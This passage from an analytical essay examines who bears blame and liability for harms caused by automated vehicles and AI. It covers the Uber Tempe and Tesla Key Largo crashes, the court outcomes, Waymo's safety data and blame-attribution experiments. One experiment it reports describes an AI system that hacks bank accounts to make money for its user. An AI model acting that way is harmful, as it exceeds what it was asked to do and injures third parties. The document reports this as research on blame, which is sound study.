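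The rules on the user-in-charge are in Part 2, which the published text of the act marks as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The government aims to implement the whole act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. So in late 2026 the central transfer of responsibility still seems not to have taken effect for British users. A 2018 statute on insurance for automated vehicles already applies, as Simmons & Simmons note in *Liability to Licensing* (2026).

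The government gives practical reasons for its programme, including the need to test vehicles safely, and does not cite an unresolved question about whom a car should hit. These reasons do not suggest that the dilemma caused the delay. If it had, a delay of this length would matter to the charge of laundering.

### How companies used the debate

Mercedes-Benz came closest to using the dilemma in public. In October 2016 one of its executives, Christoph von Hugo, suggested to *Car and Driver* that its future cars would save the people inside even if that meant harming pedestrians. He may have expected buyers to approve. An earlier study by members of the Moral Machine team had found that people want other people's cars to minimise harm but their own car to protect its passengers.

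The remark caused an outcry. Casey recounts that the company said journalists had misquoted the remark, and that its parent, Daimler, declared that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. In Nyholm's account, the company eventually left the decision to regulators or other officials. That position resembles the delivery-robot company's statement that society must decide. But the carmaker's self-driving cars were not yet on the road, so its statement could not have weakened any victim's claim.

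Other companies tried to play the debate down, as Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, did in 2015. Industry representatives complained to journalists and philosophers that talk of trolleys was stifling innovation, and Jaques reports that engineers feared it would scare the public away from a technology that could make roads safer. A company that hoped to use the dilemma to avoid responsibility would have had more reason to encourage the debate. Casey, Roff, Jaques and Nyholm criticise the debate on many other grounds, but none of them names a company that used it to defeat a lawsuit or delay a bill.

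The funding does not point to industry either. Awad and colleagues thank a fund for the ethics and governance of AI and a French research programme, mention no carmaker, and declare no competing interests. Academics raised the question, journalists spread it, and carmakers joined in through the German commission, where they held two of the 14 seats.

The debate may still have drawn attention away from other problems. Basl and Behrends say that how to program self-driving cars for accidents has dominated discussion of their ethics, and Roff thinks the focus on trolleys blinds experts to other problems. This fits the mechanism that Maitra and colleagues describe, in which a moral story crowds out a political one. But neither chapter measures the effect or shows that it led a legislator or regulator to neglect something. At least one leading participant moved on to wider issues. Jean-François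 Bonnefon, a co-author of the Moral Machine study, was first author of *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert report for the European Commission with recommendations on safety and responsibility.

On the five test questions, the power to prevent most harm lay with the companies that chose their cars' speeds, sensors and training, and with the authorities that licensed them. Both countries were considering binding rules, but there is no sign that the dilemma led anyone to drop, delay or weaken one. In Britain, the debate was separate from the question of liability, since nothing connects the 2024 act to trolley cases.

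Germany is a mixed case. Nobody could enforce a Moral Machine result or one of the commission's 20 rules, but the ban on weighing personal characteristics became a legal requirement in 2021, probably in part because of the debate. That requirement governs how manufacturers build their cars and does not by itself entitle an injured person to compensation, so the German debate also remained separate from liability law in the strict sense. Neither the debate nor the requirement settles what happens after a death, when a company has a specific failure to explain, as Uber did when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018.

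## Two fatal crashes: Uber in 2018 and Tesla in 2019

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22. In both cars, the person in the driver's seat was supposed to supervise the automation but was looking away from the road because of a phone.

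Arizona prosecutors charged only the woman in the driver's seat of the Uber car. A Florida jury put a third of the fault for the other crash on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The trolley debate was very active when both crashes happened, so its existence cannot explain why the two companies fared so differently.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but does not assign blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from data that Uber supplied. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar, a laser scanner called a *lidar*, and its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, a 44-year-old Uber employee, sat behind the wheel. The software had been driving for 19 minutes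 when it first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Predicted no path that crossed the car's |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Treated her as new and stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Treated her as new and stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
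| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as new and stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Placed her fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer round her |
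| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was approaching a right turn on its planned route, not because of Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors worked, and a continuous record of Herzberg's positions would have shown someone walking across the road. But Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it treated her as a new object after each change. The software also did not consider that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

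Uber had also restricted the braking. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not warn the operator when the delay began. After that second, the car braked up to Uber's limits if doing so could still avoid a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact. The company said it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

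Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared, which would stop it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore just have saved her, although real brakes need a moment to reach full force. If the car had started braking at once but kept to Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the braking would have built up so slowly. On this rough estimate, the limits made more difference than the one-second wait. Engineers had set the limits long before that night, by weighing the harm of needless braking against the harm of hitting someone.

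The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the standard system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also tested the standard car on a track, where it either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

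### How Uber managed the risk

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road tests. The head of operations took on that work with no experience in safety management. According to the NTSB, supervisors could review video of the operators but rarely did. Uber also applied its drug-testing policy only occasionally, and nobody tested Vasquez even after the crash.

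Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one watching the road and one recording the software's mistakes. The company then gave both tasks to a single operator with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that managers were telling staff to "crush miles" at the time, and that some employees heard the change was meant to save money. Uber denies that cost was a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that companies normally wait until their software is more mature before putting only one person in a car.

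Operators who worked alone found it harder to stay off their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine, including one who had designed the office poster warning against looking at phones. Managers seldom checked, so the true number was probably higher. On 13 March 2018, five days before Herzberg died, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and company lawyers to urge them to put a second operator back in each car. He also wrote that a much smaller fleet would greatly reduce the chance of an accident.

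Like the delivery-robot company in the opening example, Uber had an internal warning and the means to act on it. Five days is a short time to reorganise a test programme, so the email alone does not prove negligence. But Uber had made the underlying decisions months earlier, and none of them involved a moral dilemma. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the event "a crash that was predictable and avoidable".

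The agency nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. There were four signs against crossing there, but a decorative brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after Herzberg's death.

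### Settlement, prosecution and plea

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within eleven days of the crash, on terms that neither side disclosed. Vanian (2018) pointed out in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* that by settling, the company avoided a court precedent on liability for self-driving cars. No judge or jury ever questioned Uber's engineers about the braking limits. The NTSB did question the company and published what it learned, but federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

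The decision whether to prosecute Uber went to a neighbouring county because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Sheila Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Because ruling out charges against Uber removed the conflict of interest, she returned the case to the local office. She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and from then on the criminal investigation was about Vasquez.

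Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. She could have gone to prison for eight years, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

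LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* describes the argument over Vasquez's sentence. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He said that Uber should share the blame and that a crash would eventually happen with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

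### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) explains that a moral crumple zone does the reverse, protecting the technology while the operator absorbs the blame. This can happen without a company planning it, but the term applies only if the operator had limited control and others therefore gave her more of the responsibility than she deserved.

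The evidence against Vasquez is considerable. Uber prohibited phone use in its cars, and Arizona law prohibits drivers from watching a video screen. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the place where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. On her first loop of the route that night, she had looked down on the same stretch of road for 26.5 seconds without a break.

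She told investigators that her own phone was in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show no such use. Her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She pleaded guilty, so no jury had to choose between these accounts.

She could also control the car, since its brake and steering wheel worked, and her training had included pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that the street lights lit Herzberg's path well enough for this, although dark video footage from the car had made it look impossible.

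Her defenders reply that no company should have expected such attention to last. When a machine rarely fails, the person supervising it gradually stops checking, an effect psychologists call *automation complacency*. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, the car had prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, says that the NTSB correctly emphasised this loss of vigilance and then inexplicably named Vasquez as the probable cause. The agency wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, yet it treated her failure to do so as the main cause.

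Complacency explains only part of what she did. A tired or bored operator may stare at the road without taking it in, and it would be unfair to call that a crime. But starting a television programme before setting off, if that is what she was watching, is a choice. Uber could foresee that some operators would make this choice, because it had already caught 18 using their phones, and the cameras in its cars could have shown it which ones did. Both she and Uber were therefore at fault, and neither's fault reduces the other's. Uber's failure to supervise its operators made it more likely that one of them would watch a screen, and its limits on braking increased the risk that someone would die as a result.

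So the term fits only in part. It was fair to blame Vasquez, who had a duty, the means to carry it out and enough time. But Arizona placed all the criminal responsibility on her, an hourly employee, and none on the company that had decided how much would depend on her, which is the pattern Elish describes. Uber did face consequences outside the criminal courts. Arizona's governor suspended its tests in the state eight days after the crash, and the NTSB publicly criticised its safety culture.

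### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. George McGee was using it in his 2019 Model S when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the American site Electrek.

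Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They claimed that Tesla gave inadequate warnings and that the car had a *design defect*, a flaw that makes a product unreasonably dangerous even when it is built as planned. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways without junctions but let drivers use it on other roads, and that it did too little to check that drivers were paying attention. They also said Tesla's publicity led drivers to trust the system too much.

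Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He admitted that he had been reaching for his phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. This was a strong defence, because even a perfect system may be unable to stop a car whose driver is pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs replied that a better system would not have operated on that road, or would have detected much earlier that McGee had stopped paying attention.

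Tesla had been warned about inattentive drivers two years before the crash in Key Largo. In 2016, a driver using Autopilot died in a crash in Williston, Florida. After investigating, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers develop better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged and to alert one who is not.

In August 2025 the jury found for the plaintiffs on both the design and the warnings. It put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. That percentage determines Tesla's share of the *compensatory damages*, which make up for the victims' losses. The jury separately imposed *punitive damages*, which punish the defendant, only on Tesla.

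| | Total loss | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | about $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensatory damages | about $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.6 million |

The jury thus held McGee, the driver, mostly responsible and Tesla partly responsible for the same death. No jury in Arizona had the chance to divide responsibility between Vasquez and Uber in this way.

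Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the award and are the part most open to challenge. Florida law generally caps them at three times compensatory damages. If the cap is calculated from Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, it is about $128 million, and the total award falls to about $170 million. If it is calculated from the victims' whole loss, it is about $387 million, and the jury's figure stands. A reduction on this ground would not change the finding that Tesla was partly at fault.

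In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report on a later Tesla settlement. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was pending in July 2026 when several groups filed briefs supporting the company.

The later settlement concerned a 2023 crash in California, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. In May 2025 the judge in that case called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed the plaintiffs to base a claim on public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, including one that the system might be better than a human driver. Tesla settled confidentially in September 2026, before a jury heard the case. 凤凰网 reports that the company has been settling such cases faster since it failed to overturn the Florida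 verdict.

Public talk about safety can therefore increase a company's liability as well as reduce it. If Musk had said only that society faces hard questions about automated driving, the plaintiffs would have had little to use. Instead, he made a specific claim about how well the product drives, which they could test against the facts. But when a company settles confidentially, as Uber did in 2018, it pays without having to explain itself in open court.

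### The argument that liability costs lives

Tesla's supporters on appeal make two arguments. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the punitive award breaches Florida law and due process because the driver was mainly responsible and Tesla did nothing reprehensible. A court can test this argument about Tesla's conduct against the evidence. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also invoke the cap on punitive damages, but their central argument is that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which insurers and the technology trade group NetChoice joined, also asks the court to reverse.

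The argument about innovation long predates this appeal. Eleven days after Herzberg's death, Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with Family of Victim of Driverless Accident* (2018) warned that the fallout could stall the development of cars that are meant to eventually drive far better than people. Vasquez told a police officer on the night of the crash that she feared a setback for the industry.

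The strongest form of the argument starts from the number of people human drivers kill, which was more than 38,000 a year in the United States when Wired wrote about the crash. If automated cars kill fewer, more people die with every month of delay. Lawsuits cause delay because they make the technology more expensive and its costs harder to predict. They also make a company pay for the deaths its cars cause, while nobody pays it for the deaths they prevent, so it may put fewer safe cars on the road than would be best for everyone.

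The reasoning is sound, but it does not show that any particular design was reasonable. Suppose that human drivers would kill 100 people a year on certain roads and that a company's automated fleet would kill 20. Five of those 20 deaths would result from a software fault that the company could repair in a month. The fleet would save 80 lives a year, but that would not justify the five deaths, because the company could have run the same fleet without the fault. However, if fear of lawsuits delayed the whole fleet by three months, 20 more people would die, four times as many as the fault would kill in a year. Someone can consistently believe both that the company was careless and that the damages were too high.

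Uber had a safer alternative in Tempe. When it simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, which prevented the collision. Uber also changed the frequency of its radar so that Volvo's emergency braking could work alongside its own system. Uber ran the simulation itself, knowing exactly what had happened, but it did make these changes within nine months and without giving up self-driving cars. Tesla could likewise have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and kept selling it, although some drivers would have lost a feature they liked.

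Crashes also slow the technology's development. Uber stopped all its road tests the day after Herzberg's death and resumed them nine months later, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. LAist reports that other companies also had to slow their plans. No court had ordered these delays. If the prospect of liability had led Uber to keep a second operator in each car, the industry might have lost less time.

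Lawsuits still cost enough to affect what companies do. 凤凰网 cites public reports that plaintiffs are seeking up to $14.5 billion from Tesla over Autopilot and its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. Courts may award far less, but no company can ignore claims of that size. If legislators conclude that liability is holding back a life-saving product, they can change who pays without leaving victims with nothing. The US Congress did this for childhood vaccines in 1986 by setting up a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault.

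### What Waymo's crash data can show

The best evidence that automated cars save lives comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, examined 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025. They compared the crashes Waymo had reported to the federal regulator with an estimate for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, based on police records and traffic counts. They raised the human figures for some kinds of crash because people do not report every minor crash to the police.

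Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the estimate for human drivers, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company has since published similar results for well over 100 million miles.

Errors in the human estimate are unlikely to account for all of these large differences. But serious crashes are rare, so the 85 per cent rests on a small number of events and could be fairly inaccurate. The evidence on deaths is even weaker. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the distance that Kusano and colleagues studied. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. It is the right comparison for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but a sober driver in a new car would be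 harder to beat.

Waymo's good safety record in 2025 is no evidence that Autopilot was reasonably safe on a road with junctions in 2019, or that Uber was right to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Uber and Tesla both relied on a human supervisor who might stop paying attention, whereas Waymo's taxis have no such supervisor. If anything, the record weakens the claim that liability keeps safe cars off the road, since Waymo expanded while victims remained free to sue it.

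### The five questions

| | Tempe, 2018 | Key Largo, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the duty and the power to prevent the harm? | Uber, through its software, staffing and supervision; Vasquez, by watching the road; Arizona, by setting conditions for tests | McGee, by watching the road; Tesla, by limiting where Autopilot worked and checking drivers' attention |
| Who raised or used the debate? | Academics and journalists raised the ethical question; state officials and the industry appealed to innovation | Three attorneys general appealed to innovation after the verdict |
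| Which rule or claim was live? | The family's claim, which Uber settled; charges against Uber, which the prosecutor ruled out; state rules on testing, which Arizona did not adopt | The victims' claim, which succeeded and is under appeal; a Florida bill to limit liability, which stalled |
| What shows that the debate contributed? | Nothing for the settlement or the prosecutor's decision; an official cited innovation as a reason for not regulating tests | Nothing for the verdict |
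| Could an outsider enforce what the debate produced? | No | No; the plaintiffs can enforce the judgment if it survives, but a trial produced it |

Journalists treated the Tempe crash as a philosophical puzzle. Gizmodo described the case against Vasquez as the real-world form of a once academic debate, and Wired wrote that questions of fault in such cars were still largely "the stuff of thought experiments". On the evidence, this debate seems to have accompanied the decisions about liability without protecting Uber. Polk did not cite an unsettled moral question, or any other reason, for her decision, and the settlement came too soon for a long public discussion to have shaped it.

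The role of ethics debates in the regulation of testing is harder to judge. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had invited Uber to the state in 2016 after California revoked the registrations of its test cars. The committee he had already set up to oversee self-driving vehicles met only twice. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* quotes a member who told investigators that many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety". This is direct evidence of an official's reason for leaving companies alone, which critics of ethics washing usually lack. However, the committee had reached a conclusion about regulation that suited Uber, rather than waiting for society to resolve a dilemma.

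After the crash, Arizona's governor ordered the creation of an institute to study automated vehicles and recommend policies. A year later, the NTSB criticised the state because it still had no process for approving tests. The institute may have taken the place of a rule, but nobody has shown that the state would have adopted one without it.

In Florida, the appeal to innovation has so far failed to defeat a claim. The bill, which would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, stalled in a senate committee in March 2026. 凤凰网 also reports that a fundraising committee of Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accepted $25,000 from a political committee with ties to one of Tesla's lobbying firms about three weeks before he filed his brief. The journalist who first noted the timing cautioned that the firm has many clients, so the donation may have had nothing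 to do with Tesla. If the bill returns and passes, ordinary lobbying would be at least as likely a reason as public debate about ethics.

The type of court explains much more of the difference between the two companies. Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and they can decline to bring charges without fully explaining why. A civil plaintiff only has to show that her case is more likely true than not, and she can insist on a trial even if officials have no interest in it. A civil jury can also divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant. Herzberg's family could have asked a jury to divide fault as the Miami jury did, but after they settled, the only court that dealt with her death was a criminal court where Uber was not a defendant.

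## Experiments on whom people blame when machines cause harm

The charge of laundering depends on the assumption that people blame a company less when a harm is presented as a hard question for society than when it is presented as the company's own failure. Real cases are poor tests of this because each crash and its trial happen only once. In an experiment, researchers can give different people different versions of the same story and compare their answers.

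No published experiment seems to have tested whether dilemma framing changes how much people blame a company. But psychologists and economists have tested related ideas, such as whether people blame a company less when a machine made the mistake. Most of these experiments use *vignettes*, short invented stories that participants read before rating how much each party is to blame.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

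Several members of the Moral Machine team studied whom people blame for crashes like the ones in Tempe and Key Largo, where a person and a machine both fail. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) recruited 786 Americans online and described a car that kills a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver meant to correct the first one's mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

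If only the second driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver heavily, whether it was a human (87 points) or a machine (84). If a human and a machine both made mistakes, the human received 73 to 78 points of blame and the machine only 53 to 57. When two machines made the same mistakes, each received about 68. Participants therefore blamed a machine less for the same mistake when the other driver at fault was human.

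Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would tend to absolve carmakers in such cases, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed instead. Like the participants, the Miami jury put more of the fault on the driver, but it did not absolve Tesla.

The team's third study comes closest to testing dilemmas. Its 973 participants read about a car that could hit either five pedestrians or one, and that stayed on course and killed the five. In the second study, with 779 participants, the car could have swerved without hurting anyone. Here "the car's side" means the car, its manufacturer or, in the third study only, its programmer.

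| Who was driving | Who is judged | Avoidable death | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with the car as backup | Human | 73 | 39 |
| | The car's side | 49 | 37 |
| Car, with a human as backup | Human | 70 | 42 |
| | The car's side | 60 | 37 |
| Car alone | Passenger | 33 | 19 |
| | The car's side | 76 | 36 |

Blame for a self-driving car fell by more than half when the crash was a dilemma. The gap in blame between human and machine drivers shrank to between three and five points, which Awad and colleagues treat as no effect. A company would apparently gain a great deal by convincing people that a crash was a dilemma.

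But the dilemma version changed the facts as well as the description. Someone was going to die whatever the car did, and staying on course was not clearly a mistake, so participants had good reason to blame everyone less. To benefit from this effect, a company that ignored a known fault would need people to see an avoidable death as a dilemma, and the study did not test whether they would. The researchers also ran the two versions as separate studies, without assigning participants at random, so some of the difference in blame may come from who took part.

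### Who appears in the story

Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame the machine less does not hold in every study. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite other experiments on automated vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human. In their own first study, 50 British and American participants read about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the AI 78 points out of 100 for blame and the user 45, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In a second study, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the user 87 points and the AI 47.

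These participants seem to have blamed whoever chose the illegal method. But neither story mentioned the company that built the system. In a later study with 159 participants, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had either skipped its security tests or ignored the results to get to market sooner. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the theft in both cases. They also judged the user less harshly than participants in the earlier study had, but judged the AI about as harshly.

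So people do hold a company responsible for a decision it made long before the harm, provided they know about it. This suggests that framing a harm as a dilemma about society's trade-offs may protect a company mainly by leaving out its earlier decision. The experiment cannot show how much a company gains from this omission, because everyone who rated the developer had first read about its carelessness.

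Carro and Lagnado's last study suggests that merely describing an AI differently may change how much people blame its user. They told the hacking story again, but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame for the user fell from 50 points to 28, although the user had done the same thing. This resembles Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, except that here the additional candidates for blame came from describing one system in more detail. The two figures again come from separately recruited groups.

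### Delegating to a machine

After its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, the airline Lufthansa raised its fares and blamed the increase on its automated booking system. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) studied whether people let companies avoid blame this way.

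In one experiment, 149 people, mostly in their early twenties, solved logic puzzles in a laboratory at a German university. Each participant then chose whether to let their own answers or a substitute's determine another participant's payment. For some the substitute was another person, and for others an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many errors as the people in the room. The person whose payment was at stake could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4.

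Participants who would lose money because the decision-maker had failed personally still added 8.5 units on average. The average was 13.0 when the decision-maker had delegated to an algorithm that then failed. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. When the substitute was human, the averages were 7.3 after the decision-maker's own failure and 8.3 after the substitute's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

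Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks, because they do not report testing whether the reduction in blame differs between machines and people. A rough calculation from their averages and probabilities suggests that chance would produce such a contrast about one time in five. The benefit of delegating to a machine was also small, at about 44 cents. Participants did not noticeably exploit it, as 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that is not statistically significant.

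Still, these participants decided how much a real person was paid instead of only rating blame in a story, and research on discrimination points the same way. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues use the term "algorithmic outrage asymmetry" for the tendency to be less angry when an algorithm discriminates by race, sex or age than when a person does. *For Me or Against Me?* reviews later work and also reports that people are less outraged by algorithms, and that they expect algorithms to discriminate less. An employer that replaces a biased manager with biased software may therefore face less anger over the same decisions, but it may be just as liable, because discrimination law in many countries covers practices with unjustified unequal effects, regardless of intent.

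### Giving the machine a name and a personality

Companies often give their AI products a name and a friendly manner. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether this moves blame away from the company. In one experiment, 101 people read about a video company whose AI showed violent clips to a three-year-old. About half read that the AI was called Tony, was aware of its situation and liked to play the guitar, while the others read about a nameless algorithm. Everyone then divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company, its AI management team and the government.

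Tony received 10 per cent of the blame and the nameless algorithm 6 per cent. The company's share was 23 per cent with Tony and 29 per cent without, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Joo counts this as significant on a one-sided test (p = .045), but it would miss the usual threshold on a two-sided test. Most of the blame still fell on the company and the management team, which together received 53 per cent with Tony and 60 per cent without.

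The result depended on how the question was asked. In another experiment, 163 people rated each party separately on a seven-point scale, so that blaming one did not require blaming another less. Those given the humanised AI again blamed the AI more than the control group did, but they also blamed the company slightly more (6.0 against 5.6), a difference that may be due to chance. People seem to have shifted blame from the company to Tony only when the shares had to add up to 100.

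American juries often divide fault into shares that add up to 100 percent. But a machine cannot be a defendant, so a juror who blames the machine has to assign that share to someone else.

### Where the machine's share goes

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, trained them in the legal idea of fault, and gave each person two of four cases. In one case, an editor gives an AI system an author's unpublished manuscript to work on, and the system leaks it. Participants first divided the fault among the AI, the company that offered it, the user and the victim. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person, and divided the fault again without it.

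In the first round, 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They blamed it in nearly 40 per cent of answers about the two cases where the researchers had made the company contribute to the harm, compared with between 10 and 16 per cent for the two where the company had not contributed.

Three participants who judged the manuscript case each began by assigning 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, each handled the AI's share in a different way.

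| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first gave all of it to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third moved it to the victim and the user and took another 10 points off the company. If the loss were $100,000 and each party paid only for its own fault, the company would owe $55,000 if the first decided the case, $47,000 if the second did, and $30,000 if the third did.

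Of the answers that had blamed the AI, 73 per cent did not transfer its whole share of the blame to the company. This figure overstates the problem, because no rule requires the company to take all of it, and in two of the cases the company had done little to deserve it. Compared with the proportional division, 27 per cent of the answers moved blame away from the company and towards the victim or the user. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of that shift may just be people changing their minds.

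Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a victim should be able to collect the full award from any careless company or user who contributed to the harm. This would help when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, because that reduces the award.

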